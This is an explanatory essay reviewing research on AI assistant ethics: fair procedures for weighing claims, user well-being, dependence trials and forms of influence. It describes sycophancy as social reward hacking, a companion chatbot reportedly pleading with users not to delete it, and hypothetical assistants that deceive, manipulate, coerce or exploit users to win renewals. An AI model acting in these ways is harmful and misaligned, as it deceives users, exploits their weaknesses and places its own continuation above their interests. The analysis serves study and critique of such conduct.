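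*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that starts from Gabriel's 2020 paper, offers a more exact meaning for "proportionate". It uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and the talk's subtitle recommends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose two patients' assistants compete for the last hospital appointment of the week, and one patient's claim is twice as strong. If the stronger claim always wins, the weaker one counts for nothing in this case and in thousands like it. A lottery with chances of two in three and one in three gives both claims some weight. But Broome's theory doesn't measure how strong each claim is, so people who disagree about that still need a way to resolve their disagreement.

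### Four procedures

Chapter 5 suggests four procedures that could partly model a fair weighing of claims. One, *participatory value elicitation*, means asking people, especially those most affected by a technology, what they want from it. Anthropic tried this with about 1,000 American adults, according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025). Participants could vote on existing rules for a chatbot or add their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. They agreed about most statements, but two groups split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. People would have to settle a similar question to apply the four-party test.

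*Democratic deliberation* adds argument before the decision. Gabriel thought in 2020 that voting and discussion could make principles binding in a way that a good justification alone could not, because people would actually have endorsed them. Voting has its own difficulties, however. Suppose three equal groups of users vote on how a travel assistant should rank hotels:

- Group A prefers price, then quality, then low emissions.
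- Group B prefers quality, then low emissions, then price.
- Group C prefers low emissions, then price, then quality.

Two-thirds of the users prefer low prices to quality, two-thirds prefer quality to low emissions, and two-thirds prefer low emissions to low prices. Whatever rule the assistant adopts, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result, and choosing the voting method by a vote raises the same problem again. Gabriel accepted that no perfect method exists and treated designing a good one as a craft.

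*Critique of existing practices* starts from the norms that already govern similar work and keeps those that survive scrutiny. Travel agents have long earned commissions, so a developer could say the public accepts them. A critic could ask whether travellers knew about the commissions, and whether a norm that suited a high-street shop also suits a system with a million users. This procedure is quick, but it can carry old injustices into new technology if the criticism is weak.

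The remaining procedure is choice behind a *veil of ignorance*, Rawls's thought experiment. People choose principles without knowing their own position in society or moral beliefs, so they can't tailor the principles to favour themselves. Gabriel expected that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and probably want some human control over it. More tentatively, he suggested that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

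### The veil-of-ignorance experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested part of this idea at DeepMind in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 UK residents online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, and expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Each member had a separate field, and some fields had far more trees than others. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could help the members with the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants, selected at random, chose before they learned which field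 was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

| Study | People analysed | What the researchers changed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version, described in text and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger sample, with the plan registered in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Participants steered a figure in a live game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
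| 4 | 213 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. For example, if half of those who knew their field chose to help them, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Of this group in study 2, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most people who had chosen the largest total harvest dropped that principle when they stood to lose by it, whether they had first chosen behind the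 veil (29% kept it) or not (33% kept it).

The experiments are good evidence that hiding people's positions changes what they choose, and that caution is not the main cause, even though anyone behind the veil could end up with the poorest field. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and political leanings for 2.5% at most. Whether participants mentioned fairness when they explained their choice accounted for 51%. They gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

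In the other studies, the label on one principle told participants that it would help "the players who are most disadvantaged". Study 5 omitted such labels, and the effect was no longer significant. Study 5 may have been too small to detect a weaker effect, but study 1 found a large one with about as many people. Whoever describes the options may therefore influence the result.

The evidence that people stick to their choice is also weaker than the evidence for the choice itself. The additional round was hypothetical, so nobody gave up any money by keeping their principle. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference between the groups. In study 3, the researchers had to exclude 421 of the 707 participants from this analysis because differences in skill or effort had changed who was worst off.

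A more basic limit is that the game resembles only part of the problem. Participants chose between only two principles, and the veil hid their field but not their nationality, income or beliefs. Everyone in the group could receive the assistant's help, and no one played a developer with a commission to protect or a tenant with a right to stay in her home. The experiments therefore concern how to share an assistant's help among people, and don't show how to balance users against developers or the rest of society. Weidinger and colleagues call for tests with more principles, in other cultures, and with an AI that one of the parties owns. They also accept that experiments can inform a debate about values but can't settle it.

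### Many societies

The argument depends on public endorsement, but different publics may endorse different principles. Gabriel considered aligning AI with the principles of justice of whichever society uses it. Critics in the United States had already taken a similar approach, judging parole algorithms by the standards of American criminal justice. Gabriel found three problems with relying on this alone: some societies widely support oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict with one another, and AI may be hard to divide by country.

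Gabriel looked to human rights, which African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions support for different reasons. The rights with the widest support are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on violence, which don't help decide how large a commission should be. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cited a survey of 84 codes that found convergence on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but the codes differed over what these principles required. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them.

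Gabriel and Keeling reply in chapter 5 that principles can vary with local customs and the activity involved. Human rights could then set a minimum everywhere, and each society could add to it. This does not settle which principles apply when a user in Berlin has an assistant rent a flat in Lisbon. In their 2025 paper, they suggest that the assistant's conduct has to be justifiable to the people it influences, including the Lisbon tenants. If so, the relevant public is everyone affected, and no national vote or survey of Americans reaches all of them.

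### Outvoted minorities and unforeseen behaviour

Even within one country, minorities can lose out when developers merge raters' judgements into a single answer. If 60 of 100 raters think an assistant should mention a hotel's commission only when the user asks, and 40 think it should always mention it, the assistant may follow the 60 every time. Schuster and Kilov quote technical researchers who attribute this to methods that treat disagreement between raters as noise.

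This objection counts more against the common practice than against the argument. Gabriel and Keeling make the same complaint in chapter 5 and suggest better sampling of raters, jury voting and simulated deliberation as possible remedies. Minorities also lose votes in a democracy, but they have usually had a chance to argue their case first and can try again later.

More fundamentally, Schuster and Kilov deny that learning a rule from people's judgments is a legitimate way to make a collective decision, even if everyone takes part. If the public votes on whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ, voters know what they are choosing, so the losers have a reason to accept the result. If people instead judge hundreds of individual cases and a system learns its own rule from their answers, nobody knows in advance what the rule will be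 or can say afterwards how their answers affected it.

A vote on written principles, as in Anthropic's exercise, solves only part of the problem. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public that adopts three principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing: serve the common good, correct historical injustice and put marginalised communities first. The trained system then recommends long sentences for minor drug offences because it has learned to rank the common good highest, a ranking the public did not vote for.

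Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this gap is a normal part of alignment. He cites recent findings that in a substantial share of the judgements used in training, the principles conflict or don't favour either response, so someone or something has to interpret them. Many of these interpretations appear only in a model's output once people are using it, so an audit of other text can miss them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* compares raters to judges, who also have to apply abstract principles, and warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

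One reply is that legislators don't know how courts will apply a statute either, and few people think the statute illegitimate for that reason. But judges have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. An assistant would need similar checks. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that a form of contractualism, the view that morality rests on what people could agree to, might help to identify principles and guide an AI's moral reasoning efficiently. Their version, which centres on impartial deliberation, could help in cases that the agreed principles don't settle, but people would still need a way to challenge the answers.

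### Fair processes and unjust rules

A process can be fair and still produce a bad rule. Schuster and Kilov describe a society that glorifies youth, where most people agree that a self-driving car should endanger the old to protect the young. If these people are wrong, a system that learns from them will repeat their mistake, however many of them take part. Gabriel similarly wrote in 2020 that people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality.

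Gabriel has since proposed checking results as well as procedure. His 2022 essay on justice argued that certain AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A rule that sacrificed old people might fail this test however people voted. But people also disagree about rights and fair outcomes, so the check seems to impose values again, which the argument was meant to avoid.

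Gabriel could answer that a fair process assumes people are free and equal, and that basic rights follow from that assumption. This is a good answer for anyone who shares the assumption. Schuster and Kilov similarly count a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides accept basic liberal values such as tolerance and individual rights. A person who rejects those values therefore has them imposed on her. Imposing them may well be right, but it means that the ban on imposition protects only people who already accept broadly liberal values.

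### Who picks the process

The hardest objection for a company to answer is that it chooses the process. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that most alignment techniques train systems to follow policies companies write or to satisfy the revealed preferences of individual users. When Anthropic consulted the public, it chose to ask Americans and to give them existing rules to vote on. In the tree-harvesting game, DeepMind's researchers chose both principles and their wording. A company that sells an assistant also has a financial stake in what counts as fair. LaCroix says that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how competing stakeholders define the objectives of alignment and who sets the standards for evaluating it.

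When she and Gabriel spoke to Hendrix, Vallor objected to people saying that "we" have to choose. She said there is no such "we", because governments and large corporations have a disproportionate share of the power to decide. Gabriel argued that developers have a duty to anticipate a technology's effects and to encourage a wider public conversation, because they know early what it may become. Vallor replied that a conversation alone would give people "a voice, but not a say", and that the power to decide has to be shared as well.

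A developer can fairly answer that someone has to choose the first process, because none could begin if each had to be chosen by an earlier fair one. People who draft a country's first constitution face the same problem, but later generations can amend what they wrote. Participants in a company's consultation usually cannot change the consultation's design or make the company follow the result.

Schuster and Kilov propose a way to supply that power without asking citizens to vote on everything. They argue that people already accept many decisions by unelected officials and car designers because democratic institutions oversee those decisions and the people who make them can give reasons that others can contest. A developer could likewise write the detailed rules for its assistant within legal limits, as long as users and outsiders could demand reasons and seek redress. This would give up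 some of the direct public endorsement that Gabriel and Keeling want, but the company would no longer have final say over the rules.

The proposal depends on the reasons being true. If an assistant tells a user that it ranked a hotel first for its location, when it did so because of a commission, she has nothing useful to contest. Schuster and Kilov therefore want assurance that the reasons an AI system gives match how it reached its decision. They leave others to work out how to provide that assurance.

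## User well-being, preferences and dependence

People need some idea of what is good for the user to tell whether an assistant has favoured its developer at the user's expense. Chapter 6 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Nenad Tomašev, Ira Ktena and colleagues, covers theories of well-being and ways to measure it. In chapter 11 and a 2024 conference paper, *The Code That Binds Us*, Arianna Manzini and colleagues ask what makes a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate. In their chapters, both groups warn that a product can please people without doing them much good. Several randomised trials have since tested this claim.

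### A request at two in the morning

Suppose a student with a 9 a.m. exam asks his assistant at 2 a.m. to find him another gaming opponent, order an energy drink and move his alarm from 7:00 to 8:30. Whether granting these requests would be good for him depends on what well-being is, and chapter 6 describes three theories of it.

According to *hedonism*, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. An assistant built on this theory would compare his enjoyment of the next two hours with the misery of sitting an exam half asleep. It would probably discourage him, but it would find the opponent if he was having a wonderful night and was likely to pass anyway. Critics object that some things, such as a real accomplishment, are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring. They also doubt that anyone can measure pleasure well enough to compare it between people. Tomašev and colleagues reply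 that the measurement problem counts less against the truth of hedonism than against using it for practical decisions, which developers have to make.

According to *desire theories*, a life goes well when the person gets what he wants, though supporters disagree about which wants count. If they are the ones shown by his behaviour, the student wants another game, and the assistant finds one. If they are his wants for his life overall, his ambition to become a nurse may outweigh the game. On a third version, the assistant has to work out what he would want if he had time to think and knew all the facts, including how tired he will be at nine. All three versions have trouble with good surprises, because something can improve a person's life before he knows enough to want it.

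*Objective list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge, pleasure and deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them. An assistant with health and knowledge on its list would urge the student to sleep even if he insisted he didn't care about the exam. But if his opponent is a brother who lives abroad, the game also serves a deep relationship, and the list alone doesn't determine which matters more tonight. Somebody also has to write the list and decide whether it justifies ignoring what he wants.

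Tomašev and colleagues don't choose between the theories, but they ask developers to say openly which conception of well-being guides a design and to allow for cultural differences. A developer can't avoid the choice by having the assistant just follow instructions, because an assistant that moves the alarm without comment treats what the student wants at that moment as decisive.

Chapter 6 sets a minimum, that assistants should not harm users' well-being, but leaves open whether they should also aim to improve it. According to Chapter 5, an aligned assistant benefits its user. The two are compatible if "benefit" means only doing the requested task well, since an assistant can book a good flight without trying to improve anyone's life. Whether an assistant meets the minimum depends on what the user would have done without it. The assistant's help did the student little harm if he would have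 played until four anyway, but he lost two hours' sleep because of it if he would otherwise have gone to bed for lack of an opponent.

### What clicks and ratings miss

Nobody can observe well-being directly, so developers have to use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. A proxy has high *construct validity* if it closely tracks what it stands for, but the proxies that are easiest to collect often don't. Even illness can be a poor proxy. Chapter 6 cites a study of people near the end of life in which illness explained only 20% of the variation in reported well-being.

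Clicks are easier to collect than medical records, but they are probably less informative about a user's well-being. If a student with an exam coming up accepts every new game the assistant offers, his clicks look the same as those of someone enjoying a free Saturday. If he gives the assistant five stars at the time, he is rating how fast it found an opponent, and nobody asks him again after the exam.

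Measures from psychology have gaps too. The U-index records how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. By that measure, the student's night goes well until the alarm rings, and an assistant that tried to lower his score might steer him away from revision. People from different cultures may also mean different things by "seven out of ten". Chapter 6 therefore recommends using a range of proxies, choosing them with experts and the groups affected, and continuing to monitor them after release. This would help, but data on sleep, heart rate and mood is sensitive, so users give up some privacy in exchange for better measurement.

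An assistant can also change the preferences by which its developer judges it. Suppose it suggests a late game every night for three months, until the student starts asking for one himself. The logs then show the assistant satisfying a strong preference, although it helped to create that preference. Users may also adapt in ways that hide a fault. In an experiment cited in Chapter 6, researchers deliberately made a search engine worse, but people changed how they searched and succeeded as often as before.

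Hannah Rose Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues focus on this problem in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They point out that alignment research has usually treated a person's goals as stable and independent of the AI system. If long use changes both what a user wants and how she judges the results, developers are trying to meet preferences and standards that their own product has partly shaped.

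### Sycophancy and social reward hacking

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It can arise unintentionally because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of *social reward hacking*. In *reward hacking*, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clear up. In the social form, an AI system uses social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, which earns it a short-term reward but harms the user's long-term well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a high rating. A chatbot would also be doing this if it pleaded with a user not to delete it, as the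 companion app Replika has reportedly done.

Companies can also produce the same behaviour on purpose. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* quotes Replika's chief executive, who asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. Social reward hacking covers both deliberate and unintended cases, but the concept is hard to apply. A long, friendly conversation counts only if it harms the user in the long run, and developers seldom measure long-term effects. The evidence for sycophancy is therefore firmer than the evidence for social reward hacking in general.

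*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. When asked for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models responded that 51% were not at fault.

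In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a version that didn't simply endorse them. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore be rewarding the behaviour that made people less willing to repair their relationships. The study measured intentions after one conversation, so it can't show whether people actually apologised less.

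### Appropriate relationships

Manzini and colleagues use the word "relationship" because people may talk to the same assistant for years, and it may remember what they said. They set only a minimal standard for an appropriate relationship, so users can have very different ideas of a good one as long as it doesn't violate certain values. They take four values from the ethics of human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and connect each to a risk. They acknowledge that the comparison with human relationships is limited because an assistant may be unable to return a user's care or empathy.

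A relationship that never *benefits* the people in it, or consistently does them more harm than good, is probably inappropriate. The corresponding risk is direct physical or emotional harm through bad advice or disturbing content. In 2023, for example, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. People often seem to act on personal advice from AI, which makes bad advice more dangerous. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that after 20-minute conversations people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships. But in another experiment it describes, few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

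*Flourishing* means developing into the person one wants to be. Manzini and colleagues worry that an assistant that always agrees will deprive users of the friction that helps people grow. One Replika user praised her companion for lacking the "baggage, attitude, ego" that people come with. She might stop questioning her own assumptions, or begin to expect the same compliance from her friends. Manzini and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't close off the possibility of using an assistant for self-improvement, though they don't claim that everyone should use one that way.

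*Autonomy* means acting on motives of one's own. Emotional attachment to an assistant can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy, but some users find the assistant very hard to leave, and someone could exploit that to influence them. Borrowing from medical ethics, Manzini and colleagues say consent is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, acts voluntarily and has the relevant information. A user who accepts a price rise because she can't bear to lose her companion may not be acting voluntarily. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers avoid features designed to encourage emotional dependence, such as having an assistant say it missed the user, and that they test for unintended dependence. Therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with distance, may offer a model.

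*Care* means attending to another person's needs, and it matters most when one side has more power. The risk here is *material dependence*, in which users would face practical difficulties if they stopped using an assistant. Chapter 11 gives the example of a visually impaired user whose assistant helps him find his way around cities, so he turns down a programme that would do the same. If the developer withdraws the assistant, he may be stranded.

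Something similar happened to users of Replika, for emotional reasons more than practical ones. In early 2023 its developer, Luka, discontinued some of the companions' features. Users said they felt as if they had lost a best friend, or as if a partner had "got a lobotomy". Users of other companions have grieved when a company shut down the whole service. Developers can have good reasons for changes like these, so a duty never to change a companion would be too strict. In February 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it didn't verify their ages.

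Manzini and colleagues ask instead that developers take steps to limit the harm when they discontinue a service. They think the moral reasons behind a doctor's or therapist's duty of care plausibly apply to developers too, but they do not go as far as Lange, who claims that developers are fiduciaries. A developer might give six months' notice and help the visually impaired user join the programme he turned down. A company that has run out of money may be unable to do either, so the duty would protect users best if developers planned for closure before people came to depend on them.

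### What the trials found

Chapter 11 relied mainly on news reports, earlier technologies and comparisons with human relationships. Three later trials randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed them for at least three weeks. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the first, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported the second. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the most recent.

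| Trial | People and duration | What the researchers varied | Main differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | Engaging voice compared with text: loneliness 0.03 lower (scale of 1 to 4), emotional dependence 0.11 lower (scale of 1 to 5) |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; memory of past chats or none | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding: sadness at parting 6.0 points higher out of 100, emotional health no different |
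| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks, 12 conversations | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot | Sycophantic compared with neutral: satisfaction with social interactions 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, time spent with others no different |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers allowed for how they started. This doesn't show that the chatbot was responsible, because the researchers didn't assign people to long or short sessions, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell why average loneliness fell slightly over the month. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants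 were paid $100 and spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, when the minimum was five. Most of them used it far less than the heavy users who cause the greatest concern.

The random comparisons in this trial are more reliable. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (by 0.03 points) but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06), which doesn't fit a simple account in which intimacy causes dependence. Loneliness and dependence can evidently move in opposite directions, so a developer that monitors only one may miss a problem with the other.

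Kirk and colleagues tested the link between design and attachment more directly. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have experiences. On a 100-point scale, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were more interested in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100.

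They showed no measurable improvement in emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction. The difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from chance.

In 23% of participants, attachment to the chatbot grew while liking for it fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a possible sign of dependency, though it isn't a clinical diagnosis. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show it. When people also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, and the researchers' tests of 100 models suggest that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to that level.

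Whether the chatbots met chapter 6's minimum of doing no harm depends on the comparison. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from doing something more beneficial with the time. The study doesn't establish this, because they didn't randomly assign people to the month-long and single-use groups.

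The three-week trial of sycophancy bears on the fear that people will come to expect their friends to be as agreeable as an assistant. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one, by 0.20 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single sycophantic conversation, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take slightly more effort.

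Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with other people, though, so the trial does not support the worry that they would withdraw from others. The effects were also no stronger in people with weak social ties, whom a reader of chapter 11 might have expected to be most at risk. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the effects of sycophancy may be smaller in everyday use.

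None of the three trials lasted long enough to show effects over years, and all were too small to detect rare but severe harms. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, there would probably be none in a trial of 2,000 people, but there would be 10,000 among a product's 100 million users. The trials also tested chatbots that only talk, so no participant relied on one to manage a calendar or find the way home, and material dependence remains a conjecture.

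### The charge of paternalism

A developer that designs for users' long-term good may be replacing their judgement with its own. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choices for her own good, and Manzini and colleagues themselves warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions. In a study that gives this objection some support, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. If most adults prefer it, it isn't obvious that a company should withhold it.

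These people had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, and early preferences can mislead. In the four-week trial, the relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their initial advantage as people came to like them less and the alternatives more. A developer that acted on users' later preferences would still be giving them what they want. But this answers only part of the charge, because people still slightly preferred the relationship-seeking versions after twenty sessions.

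What people ask for also matters. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An assistant can reasonably comfort someone who wants comfort after a bad day. But if a user asks whether her business plan is sound, an assistant that praises a bad plan hasn't given her the judgement she asked for. Honest criticism isn't paternalistic in that case, because she requested it.

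The case of the student at 2 a.m. is harder because his request is clear. The assistant can remind him of the exam in one sentence, which gives him a reason to stop and leaves the decision to him. If he still wants to play, it should normally find the opponent. The consequences fall mostly on him, and he may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that he has already decided to drop the course. The developer's proxies for his well-being are also too weak to justify overruling him.

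The answer changes if he told the assistant on Sunday not to let him play past midnight before an exam. His current wish then conflicts with an earlier one about exactly this situation. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* suggests that assistants could add friction to protect long-term goals. This assistant might make him wait ten minutes before it finds an opponent. The delay would give some weight to Sunday's instruction but still let him change his mind, which a lock he couldn't open would prevent.

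An assistant has more reason to refuse a request when one of the conditions for valid consent is missing. A child may not have the capacity to decide, and a person in a crisis may not be choosing freely. A user with a gambling problem who asks an assistant to book a fourth weekend in Las Vegas may or may not meet these conditions. If she gambles more than she would like but can still decide, the assistant should warn her and then book. If she has lost control of her gambling, her request carries less authority, and declining to book is easier to defend. An assistant often can't tell which is true, so letting users set limits in advance would help.

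Developers deserve less benefit of the doubt when their own product has created the user's wish. If an assistant has suggested late games to a student for three months, its developer can't justify providing them just because he now asks for them. The developer could stop the suggestions without overriding any of his requests.

A company's idea of what is good for users may also suit the company. Telling a student to go to bed ends the session, so the developer gains nothing from it that night. Advice to confide in the assistant instead of a friend would deserve more suspicion. The designers of Flourish, a well-being app for students described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), made it a principle to encourage connections with other people and communities. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect that much of assistants' benefit may come from helping people strengthen their ties with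 one another.

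## Persuasion, manipulation and other kinds of influence

An assistant can strongly influence a decision even when it leaves the choice to its user. It might give her good reasons, play on her fears or hide a fact, and the method it uses matters even if she makes the same choice each time. Chapter 9 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Seliem El-Sayed, Sasha Brown, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, distinguishes five kinds of influence and discusses when they are acceptable. Google DeepMind has since run an experiment on manipulation with more than 10,000 people.

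### Five ways to get a renewal

Suppose a user's £10-a-month subscription to her assistant runs out on Friday, and the developer has given the assistant the goal of getting her to renew.

*Rational persuasion* means influencing a person by giving her reasons. The assistant might tell her that she used it on 22 days last month and that it found her a train ticket £30 cheaper than the one she was about to buy. She can check both claims and still decide that the service isn't worth £10.

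*Manipulation* typically bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. The assistant might wait until a user is anxious about a deadline and then list every appointment she has ever missed. The list may be accurate, but the assistant has chosen the facts and the moment to keep her from thinking clearly.

*Deception* is an attempt to give someone a false belief, for instance that the price will double on Saturday. Many philosophers treat it as a special case of manipulation. Language models also state falsehoods that serve no goal, and chapter 9 is cautious about saying that an assistant can literally intend to deceive. An invented price rise misleads the user whether or not the assistant intended to deceive.

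*Coercion* leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. The assistant might threaten to forward her private messages to her employer unless she renews. Unlike most victims of manipulation or deception, she knows what is happening.

*Exploitation* takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. Suppose a user has prepared a visa application with the assistant. It is due on Friday, and she has no time to start again elsewhere. The assistant then raises the price to £200. She may be better off paying than missing the deadline, but the assistant still wrongs her by using her need to extract an unfair price. If the assistant had created the emergency by locking her documents, this would be coercion.

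These labels describe how influence works and don't settle whether it is wrong. One message can also fit several of them.

### What makes influence acceptable

Chapter 9 evaluates influence by whether it causes harm and whether it respects autonomy and dignity, the worth that all people have equally. Rational persuasion usually meets these standards, but an honest argument may still lead someone to do something harmful. The philosopher Akhlaghi also argues that some choices, such as whether to become a parent, change who a person is, and that even a good argument about such a choice can intrude on the person's right to discover that change for themselves.

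Some influence that bypasses reasoning seems harmless because it benefits the person influenced. On German motorways, for example, painted lines get closer together before a hazard, which makes drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they slow down.

In the renewal case, much depends on whose interests the assistant serves. If she barely uses it, the developer gains £120 a year at her expense. Indifference to her interests counts against the developer even if it wishes her no harm. It also matters how much she knows. She may realise that the assistant is selling something but not that it used her calendar to choose the moment. Partial disclosure can also mislead users, as when a fitness assistant says it is designed to improve their health but omits that it is also designed to keep them engaged.

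Expectations and power also matter. People expect a sales pitch from a shop, but not from a companion they confide in. A threat is worse when the person making it controls something the victim needs. Failed attempts do less damage than successful ones, but outsiders can seldom tell which of many influences changed someone's mind, so Chapter 9 treats a likely effect as reason enough for concern.

### What assistants add

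Salespeople have always used these techniques, but assistants have access to more personal data. Chapter 9 describes how an online casino could use betting patterns to identify gambling addicts and offer them a free bet when their cursor movements suggest they are about to leave. An assistant that reads its user's email and calendar could learn about far more weaknesses than the casino could.

Fluent speech also helps an assistant influence users, because people tend to believe speakers who seem knowledgeable, and an assistant can sound like an expert on almost anything. It can answer each objection and try another approach if one fails. Over a long acquaintance, the user comes to trust the assistant more, and its influence can grow in steps too small for the user to notice. Much of the evidence in chapter 9 for these effects comes from people influencing other people, so how far it applies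 to assistants needs to be tested.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

A companion paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), separates two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* comes from what a person does or believes after being influenced. *Process harm* comes from the way the influence works, when it damages her ability to decide for herself.

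Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If the assistant frightens the user into renewing something she turns out to need, she suffers process harm but loses no money. If the assistant gives her honest reasons to renew and the payment then overdraws her bank account, she suffers only outcome harm. On this view, manipulation always involves some process harm, though other moral considerations can outweigh it.

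El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Counting calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think that people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong, and that manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely by leading people to choose badly.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If a false claim about a price rise persuaded 100,000 users to spend £10 each, the developer would gain £1 million, but it would be hard to show that any one user suffered significant harm. A test for process harm would cover the false claim without requiring proof of significant harm.

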